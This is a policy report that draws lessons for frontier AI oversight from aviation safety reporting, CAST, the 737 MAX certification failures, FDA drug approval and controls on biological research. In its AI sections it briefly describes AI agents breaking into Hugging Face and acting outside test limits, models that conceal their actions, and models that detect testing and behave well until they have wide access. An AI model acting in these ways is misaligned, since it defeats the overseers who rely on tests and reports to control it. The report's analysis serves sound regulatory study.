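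On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. A controller knew that both crews expected to cross the same line at the same altitude and at the same minute, but he had no duty to warn them because they were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to watch for other aircraft themselves. Two more collisions in 1958, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed another 61 people. That August, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which put civil and military air traffic under one agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and gave it the power to write safety rules. Aviation's well-known cooperative arrangements developed around these statutory powers.

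### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other operators' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

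The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975, but pilots' groups and most other aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to an earlier study of near-collisions, in which they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied. The FAA could also punish anyone who admitted a mistake. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. The new system opened on 15 April 1976.

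The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report of a hazard or mistake.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends those reports to the authorities with the names still on them.
3. For all other reports, NASA returns the strip that identifies the sender, stamped with the time, and keeps no copy.
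4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. It promptly passes urgent hazards to the FAA and others without names.
5. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the sender can use the strip to prove that they reported it.

The proof matters because the FAA waives the penalty for people who report their own violations, if they meet certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

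Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong height and a controller tells the FAA. If she reported the mistake to NASA eight days after it happened, the FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. If she knew of the mistake at once but waited twelve days to report it, she gets no waiver.

The first version of the waiver was more generous, since one report filed within five days protected everybody involved in the incident. In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would keep the reports confidential but end the waiver. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked 116 more. He complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

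The pilots' groups feared that people would stop filing reports. John Burton, the chairman of a House subcommittee, replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, check with NASA within the required 45 days. Bond settled for a compromise. His complaint still had some merit, since a pilot who endangered passengers in front of witnesses could escape punishment if somebody else had filed a report. The current rules address much of that complaint by protecting only the person who reports, and only for honest mistakes.

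The FAA and NASA created the reporting system by agreement, without a specific statute. They relied on general powers that Congress had given them in 1958 and on the FAA's discretion over whom to penalise. A regulation now bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, with the same exceptions for crimes and accidents. That regulation names NASA as the recipient, which helped to build trust, according to AOPA, an association of private pilots. The waiver is less secure because it appears in a circular that expressly lacks the force of law. Even so, the arrangement has lasted fifty years, and the FAA says NASA has never breached anyone's confidentiality.

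NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. Researchers and regulators also search the reports for patterns, and NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.

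NASA concedes that it is impossible to know how many accidents this has prevented. *ASRS*, a NASA paper on the system, also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. Reports of near-collisions might rise because pilots are flying more dangerously, or only because more pilots are reporting them. Reports are therefore good for discovering hazards and explaining how they arise, but poor for measuring how common they are.

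### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Thirteen major fatal accidents on American airlines killed 841 people between July 1994 and January 1997. In August 1996, President Bill Clinton issued an executive order creating a commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore. In February 1997, the commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and for the FAA and industry to write a joint safety plan. The airlines' association, Boeing and the largest pilots' union had formed their own safety team the month before, according to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. The two efforts merged into the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

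CAST has one chair from industry and one from government. Its members also include engine makers, air traffic controllers, NASA and the Defense Department. AeroSafety World (2007) describes how they choose safety measures:

1. A team of analysts takes one type of accident, reconstructs what happened in past cases and lists possible remedies. The first team studied ten crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground, and listed 106.
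2. A second team judges how well each remedy would work and whether the industry could afford it, finish it on time and avoid a lengthy rule-making process.
3. A standing data team estimates how far each remedy would have reduced the risk in each past accident, and at what cost.
4. Senior officials and executives, who can commit their organisations, agree on a plan that names who will do what and by when.
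5. The data team tracks whether members carry out the plan and how much risk it removes.

Members may not pass on sensitive data without its owner's consent. CAST also rejects expensive remedies that would add little safety. It estimated that the measures it had adopted by 2007 would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. An AI developer deciding whether to delay a model has no comparable estimate to show its shareholders.

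The goal soon changed from reducing fatal accidents to reducing fatality risk. The *Fatality Risk Overview* from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, defines this risk as a person's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. Each crash is counted as the share of people aboard who died, so one that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Analysts add up these shares and divide by the total number of flights. A small plane therefore counts as much as a large one. The measure excludes hijackings and other attacks.

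From 1987 to 2000, the total was 43.9 full planeloads in about 118 million flights, or one for every 2.7 million. Loss of control in the air accounted for 60 per cent of the total and flying into the ground for another 19 per cent, so CAST could tackle about four-fifths of the risk by studying only two types of accident.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. This figure makes sense only as a comparison of average rates over several years, most likely with CAST's baseline of 1987 to 1996. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists one death in 1998 and three in 2008, so a direct comparison of those two years would probably show no improvement. The dates are also imprecise, since SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* gives the same 83 per cent as the result by 2007.

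Later data support a fall of roughly that size. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives totals that one can compare with the earlier ones:

| | 1987–2000 | 2000–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft | 77 | 65 |
| Full planeloads killed | 43.9 | 13.9 |
| Full planeloads killed per year | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Average share of people aboard who died | 57% | 21% |

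Yearly deaths fell by about 81 per cent, even without adjusting for changes in traffic. Accidents fell by only about half, which means much of the drop in deaths came from fewer of the kinds of crash that kill everyone on board.

CAST deserves only part of the credit. AeroSafety World reports that CAST's data team estimated that its measures had cut the risk by 73 per cent by late 2007, but the team calculated this from past accidents and was assessing CAST's own work. The FAA credits the 83 per cent fall partly to new aircraft and regulations. Flying also became safer elsewhere. A study by Arnold Barnett, reported by MIT News, found one passenger death per 1.3 million boardings worldwide in 1988–1997 and one per 2.7 million in the next decade, a fall of about 52 per cent. The American fall was steeper, which suggests that CAST helped, although the two falls were measured differently and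 other countries copied some of CAST's work.

CAST relies on agreement among members who joined voluntarily, and the president contributed only a commission and a target. But the FAA could make a remedy compulsory, and airlines knew that if they ignored one, a rule might follow. In 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to install improved terrain warning systems, one of the main remedies for crashes into the ground.

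Sharing data also does not guarantee that anybody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 cases since 2021 in which airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there, and members of both parties asked why the FAA had not acted, Air Freight News reports. By August 2025 the FAA had set up a broader U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which is also voluntary, to look for risks across the whole system, according to the Federal Register.

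### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before an airline can fly passengers in it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so Congress has long allowed it by statute to delegate some of the work of examining designs and tests to qualified private people, including manufacturers' own employees. Many of these employees used to report directly to the FAA, but a rule it adopted in 2005 let companies select and manage them. The FAA had wide discretion over how much work to delegate.

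For the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated duties. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. The same failure caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

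Official investigations found that Boeing had not told the FAA, or had not told the right people there, several important things:

- Boeing gave MCAS much more power during development. The safety analysis that FAA engineers received described software that could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, while the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees.
- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.
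- The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not know that MCAS could operate at low speeds. It agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training group, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

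The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, it estimated that about 15 more could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and Europe followed a day later. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and lifted the order 20 months later. It needed no new law to ground the aircraft, because its statute already allowed emergency orders.

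Congress changed the certification system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each person who does delegated work and check the assumptions behind new critical features before it delegates their certification. The act also penalises managers who pressure these staff, and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

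Employees can still fear retaliation after a law forbids it. An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against employees who raised concerns. In January, a fuselage panel had blown off a MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA responded by refusing to let Boeing increase production, which allowed it to put pressure on the company without grounding every aircraft.

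Delegating certification can be reasonable. Airline travel became far safer while the FAA was delegating much of its certification work, and company engineers often know a design better than anyone in government. But the FAA had to understand a design to judge what to delegate, and it depended partly on the company for that understanding.

### What could carry over to AI

An AI auditor would face the same difficulty. The companies hire the Accord's auditors themselves, and these auditors are in a weaker position than Boeing's delegated staff because no agency has the power to certify a model, so none can delegate that power. The history of MCAS also suggests that any testing agreement should require a developer to tell its testers if it substantially changes a model after they have examined it, since their findings may no longer apply.

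Of all the parts of the aviation system, AI most clearly lacks the independent investigator. The NTSB can take charge of evidence and demand records and testimony. It cannot fine anyone, and courts cannot admit its conclusions in suits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to be guarded. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose the outside investigators and the dates they would cover. A presidential commission like the one on Three Mile Island would need help from Congress, or from an agency with its own powers, to obtain logs that a developer refused to hand over. Independent investigations are useful even for voluntary work. CAST's first team could compare ten crashes because official investigators had already established what happened in each.

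AI probably produces enough small incidents to learn from. Agents run constantly and leave detailed records that developers can search automatically, whereas NASA depends on a pilot remembering an incident and choosing to report it. By one count, AI developers disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October, fewer than NASA receives in a few hours, but most of their near misses presumably never become public.

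Small AI incidents are less certain to resemble the large ones people fear. The United and TWA crews made the same mistake, so a warning about the first could have prevented the second. An agent that files a visa form on a live website has something in common with one that breaks into a company, because both went outside the limits of a test. But a model that deliberately concealed its actions might cause no visible small incidents before a serious one. Reports would help least with that danger, and developers would need tests designed to provoke concealment.

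Aviation also benefits from common designs. Hundreds of airlines fly the same few aircraft, so a problem one airline discovers is relevant to many others, and those aircraft stay in service for decades. AI developers each train their own models and replace them within months. CAST's first analysis took about a year, and in that time a frontier developer may release several new models. A remedy that involves retraining one model also may not work on another.

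Developers have similar test networks, browsing tools and monitoring software, and an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) could start with those. Its members would first need a shared measure of harm, which the government's October guidance does not provide. A developer can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, while an airline has to modify its aircraft one by one.

Protection for people who report looks the easiest to copy. NASA already runs a similar system for railways and has presented the model to a cybersecurity audience (NASA, 2021). To win over the aviation groups, the aviation system's founders agreed to remove the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft. But with fewer than ten frontier AI developers, a description of an unusual incident could identify the company, and perhaps the team, even with the names removed.

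The waiver would also be worth less to AI engineers than to pilots, because the FAA controls pilots' licences and AI engineers have no licence to lose. Engineers are more likely to fear their employer, and the companies fear lawsuits. The limit on liability that the Super Intelligence Force discussed in November concerns companies and would not stop a developer from dismissing an engineer who reported the developer. Broad protection against dismissal would need a statute, as it did for Boeing's employees.

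Choosing who receives the reports is easier, but the choice matters, because the FAA's 1975 programme failed when pilots distrusted the agency. CAISSI, which receives voluntary reports under the October guidance, understands the models. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Anthropic's models off the market in June, so AI companies and their staff may distrust it too. The administration could instead ask an agency with no power over developers to collect the reports and remove the names. Two agencies could arrange that by agreement, as the FAA and NASA did.

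## Medicines and biological research: approval before sale, and control through funding

Medicines, like aircraft, need federal approval before a company can sell them. Congress made that rule in two steps, 24 years apart, each after a drug disaster. In biological research, by contrast, scientists and officials have controlled risky experiments since the 1970s mostly without a statute, through voluntary agreement and conditions on grants.

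### How the burden of proof moved

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing it. In 1937 a Tennessee company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It released 240 gallons without any toxicity tests, according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the deaths at 107, many of them children, in its *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the company had labeled the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

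A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years until the deaths led Congress to pass it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to file evidence that a new drug was safe. Clarke's *50 Years* explains that the company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, therefore overstates the requirement when it calls it "pre-market approval". A drug was in effect approved if its reviewer ran out of time, and by 1962 companies had filed 13,000 applications, more than 500 a year.

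One of these applications, in September 1960, was for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad were prescribing for morning sickness. The FDA assigned it to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, who judged the safety data incomplete. Each time the company sent more, she found that incomplete too, and the 60 days began again. She had still not approved the drug in late 1961, when reports linked it to severe birth defects. It caused more than 10,000 cases worldwide. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market, but the law let a company give doctors an unapproved drug to try out on patients. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way, in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated trial.

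Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug laws for two years with little success. After the Washington Post told Kelsey's story, Congress passed the Drug Amendments of 1962, which made several changes:

- Nobody may sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it, so the agency's silence no longer counts as consent.
- The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the label claims. The act defines this as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts.
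- The FDA can set conditions for human trials, and researchers must normally get the patients' consent.
- The company must report what happens after the drug goes on sale. The government can withdraw its approval, or suspend it at once if there is an imminent hazard.

If the FDA rejects a drug, the company can demand a hearing and then appeal to a federal court. But the company has to show that the drug is safe, and the FDA must reject it if there is too little information to tell. The new effectiveness standard also applied to drugs already on sale. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review about 4,000 drugs that the agency had cleared on safety alone, and the review eventually found more than 1,000 products ineffective.

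### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A new drug now normally goes through five stages:

1. The company tests it in the laboratory and on animals.
2. The company sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The trials may begin 30 days after the FDA receives this filing, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* has the text of the rule.
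3. Researchers usually run three phases of trials. They give the drug to a few dozen people to look for harm, then to as many as several hundred patients to find the right dose, and then often to thousands, comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment.
4. The company applies to sell the drug. Under the eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the FDA has 180 days to approve it or send a letter explaining why it can't, though the two sides can extend this. The agency's own goal is six months for priority drugs and ten for the rest.
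5. The company keeps reporting side effects for as long as it sells the drug.

In 2025 the FDA's main drug centre received more than 3,000 trial filings and approved 46 drugs new to the American market, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Most candidates fail between the second stage and the fourth, though the failure rate can't be calculated from these two figures, because they describe different drugs and some filings concern new uses of old ones.

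### Thirty days for a drug trial and thirty days for a model

The June 2026 order on AI testing, Executive Order 14409, also has a 30-day period. The resemblance is mostly in the number.

| | Human trial of a drug | Covered frontier model under the order |
|---|---|---|
| What comes after the 30 days | The first dose to a volunteer | Release to trusted partners |
| Must the company take part? | Yes | No |
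| Who may say no? | The FDA | Nobody |
| On what evidence? | The company's laboratory and animal results, and its trial plan | A classified hacking benchmark, which settles only whether the model is covered |
| What if the evidence is thin? | The FDA can stop the trial for that reason | The developer can go ahead |
| What appeal is there? | A request to lift the hold, then appeals within the agency | None, since the order creates no enforceable rights |

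The order is weaker than even the 1938 Act, under which the FDA could at least object.

Drug companies have complained about the hold. When the FDA was rewriting its trial rules, one commenter suggested that a hold should not take effect until the company had exhausted every appeal, unless patients' safety or rights were at stake. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that reviewers had little time to decide whether a study should begin, and it kept the immediate hold. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1999) requires the agency to answer a request to lift a hold within 30 calendar days.

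A drug company facing a formal hold has rights that an AI developer facing an informal request does not. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, the company had no written reasons to answer and no deadline to hold them to.

The order's 30-day wait also comes later in development than the FDA's, when a model is nearly finished. The FDA's wait protects the first people exposed to a drug, years before anyone can buy it. The closest equivalent for AI would be a check before a developer first lets a new model act as an agent on a network with any route to the outside.

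### The cost of delay

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the agency charge companies for reviews, and 9.9 months after a 2012 law widened the use of faster procedures. If a drug saves 10,000 lives a year, approving it 16.7 months sooner would save about 14,000 people. But if the drug turns out to be deadly, patients would be exposed to it for 16.7 months longer.

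Critics of the FDA say it worries too much about approving harmful drugs. A reviewer who approves one will face its victims and a congressional hearing, whereas people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it exists. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics pointed out that the number had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in Britain, though by less. Nobody can count the harmful drugs that companies dropped because they knew they would have to prove them safe and effective.

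There is better evidence about the speed of review than about whether to require review at all. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews after 1992 saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency doctors, reports that only 2 to 3 per cent of new drugs first went on sale in the United States in the 1980s, compared with 60 per cent in 1998. Much of the old delay therefore came from having too few reviewers, and Congress could reduce it without ending the approval requirement.

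However, some of the speed came from requiring less evidence. About three-quarters of the drugs approved after the 2012 law used at least one special designation or faster route, and Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how much these drugs help patients. Deadlines may also carry a risk. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although the agency disputed some of their data.

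The FDA still turns companies down. According to its preliminary figures for applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year, it approved 76 per cent of those for priority drugs and 68 per cent of those for standard drugs at the first attempt. The FDA reports a rate of 85 per cent for the new drugs it approved in 2025, but that figure leaves out the drugs it has not approved.

A president's appointees can change a good deal within the statute, but their changes may not last as long as the duty to get approval, which has outlasted a dozen presidents. In 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, began a pilot programme to review favoured drugs in one to two months, and he later said the agency would ask for one main trial instead of the traditional two. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School objected that reviewers usually analyse a company's data from scratch and that it was unclear what they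 would leave out to finish so soon, according to The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*. The FDA awarded 22 places in the pilot, but none after Makary left in May 2026. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, wrote in November that the agency had reportedly dropped the pilot, though the health department says it is continuing.

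### The recombinant DNA pause and the guidelines of 1976

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would put genes from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and infect people. The letter had no legal force, but no scientist is known to have broken the pause.

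In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists continued to put off the most dangerous experiments.

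The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It needed no new statute because it made following them a condition of its grants. Universities and individual researchers who ignored the guidelines could lose their funding. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, the NIH took away some of his grants.

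A company with no grants had no funding to lose if it ignored the guidelines. Most firms said they would follow them voluntarily, and the NIH later offered to review their plans in confidence. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to bind everyone, but none became law. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed its own ordinance that year, which covered private laboratories too.

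The guidelines put some grant holders at a disadvantage. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. Genentech, a private start-up in California, avoided the strictest rules by using a gene that chemists had built from scratch, and produced human insulin first. Genentech still had a reason to behave well that AI developers lack. It couldn't sell the insulin until the FDA approved it in 1982.

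The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years. The episode gives some hope that rivals can pause, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Few laboratories could do the work, nearly all of them wanted to publish it, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2025

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or bacterium, sometimes making it more infectious or deadly, to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. The NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health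 department introduced a review of risky proposals before funding.

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which directed officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. The order also directed them to suspend dangerous federally funded experiments, as far as the terms of each grant allowed, at least until the new policy was ready.

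Trump's order has stronger penalties than the 2014 pause. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding at once and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Each grant must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue an institution for fraud if it falsely claims to comply. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomes parts of the order but warns that the order threatens research that protects Americans from disease.

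| Control | What a scientist who ignored it could lose | Whom it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of 1974 | The respect of colleagues | Nobody, as far as is known |
| NIH guidelines of 1976 | Grants | Private companies |
| Funding pause of 2014 | New money for the project | Private and foreign money, and existing grants |
| Order of 2025 | All federal life-science funding for up to five years | Laboratories without federal money |

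The 2025 order acknowledges the gap in the last row. It gives the White House science office 180 days to plan how to control research that receives no federal funding, and to propose legislation where the government lacks the power to do so.

Most frontier AI development falls outside the reach of federal funding conditions, because investors and customers pay for it. Losing federal grants for five years could close a virology laboratory, but Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its models even under threat of losing a $200 million Pentagon contract. Funding conditions would work better on university AI research, which is seldom at the frontier.

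The biology order requires federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a federal framework for screening orders, which helps keep the ingredients of a pathogen from customers who might misuse them. Suppliers have a reason to comply even if they receive no grants themselves, because their customers do. In the same way, agencies could require the universities and hospitals they fund to use only AI models that an outside body has tested. The condition would have to fit the purpose of each grant, and a developer could still decide that those customers weren't worth the effort.

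### The argument for an approval agency

When Kevin Hassett compared AI models to medicines in May 2026, he was repeating an idea that researchers had already examined in detail. The argument has four premises:

1. A frontier model is a definite product, which its developer finishes before selling it.
2. An agency can measure something about the model that separates an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one.
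3. Tests before release predict how the model will behave in use.
4. The harm that approval prevents is greater than the cost of waiting for it.

If all four are true, Congress should forbid the release of a frontier model without approval, as it did for drugs in 1962. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that such a system deserves serious consideration. The system would cover only the largest projects and require approval twice, before large-scale training and again before deployment. But Carpenter and Carson Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly.

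One of their main reasons is that the product is hard to define. Every pill in a bottle contains the same molecule, but a model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and how many copies work together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted as a group, and a test of one copy might have missed what they could do. But the FDA doesn't approve a bare molecule either. It approves a drug at a given dose for a given use, and the company must seek approval again before making an important change. The agency had also cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, and since 2022 Congress has let it approve planned changes to a device in advance. The same approach would work fairly well for a model's tools and permissions. A developer could get approval for a model that lacks free access to the internet, then seek approval again before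 adding it. The approach would work less well for purpose, because a general model has millions of uses, while a device that reads X-rays has one.

The second premise is harder to defend. A drug trial can measure deaths or heart attacks, but nobody has yet seen the worst outcomes of an AI model, and Carpenter and Ezell stress that experts cannot put reliable odds on them. Supporters could answer that drug regulators often accept a substitute measure. From 1992 to 2022, the FDA approved 133 drugs through a route that allows a substitute, such as a smaller tumour, if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A model's failure to complete a realistic attack on a power company would be a substitute of this kind.

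Substitute measures can mislead, though. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. A larger trial that measured deaths then found that heart attack survivors taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. No one can run such a trial for an AI catastrophe, so an agency would have to rely on substitute measures for much longer.

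How well tests predict harm in use depends partly on how rare the harm is. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Testers would need about three million tasks without serious harm to be equally confident that an AI agent causes it in fewer than one task in a million. Developers have an advantage over drug researchers because they can run that many simulated tasks automatically. But if people gave the agent 100 million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 100 cases of serious harm each day.

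The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Attackers search for ways to make a model dangerous, which patients don't do with a drug. Developers have also reported that models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test could be weak evidence of how they behave in real use. Releasing a model to more people in stages, as researchers do with a drug, would produce some evidence from real use, but it would help little against a model that behaved well until it had wide access.

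A review as long as the FDA's would not work for AI, because developers would have replaced many models before the agency reached a decision. A much faster review would need many more testers, and fees from developers could help pay for them, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA. In 2016 a company paid the FDA about $2.4 million to apply for approval of a drug. At the recent pace of about 24 models a year, the same fee would raise about $57 million, nearly six times what the Commerce Department's testing centre received in 2026. A developer could easily afford it, but Congress would have to authorise the charge, and critics already complain that the FDA depends on fees from the companies it judges.

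The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Certified Safe* lists several steps that governments should pursue before applying approval to frontier models, while Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with lighter rules could overcome some of their objections. The 1938 Act is a plausible model for the time in between, though even this lighter version would need a statute. A developer would have to file its test results and wait 30 days, and could then release the model unless the agency objected and gave its reasons. That would take fewer staff than full approval, because the agency could concentrate on the filings that raised concerns. Its weakness is that the outcome would depend on whether the reviewer was as stubborn as Kelsey was in 1960.
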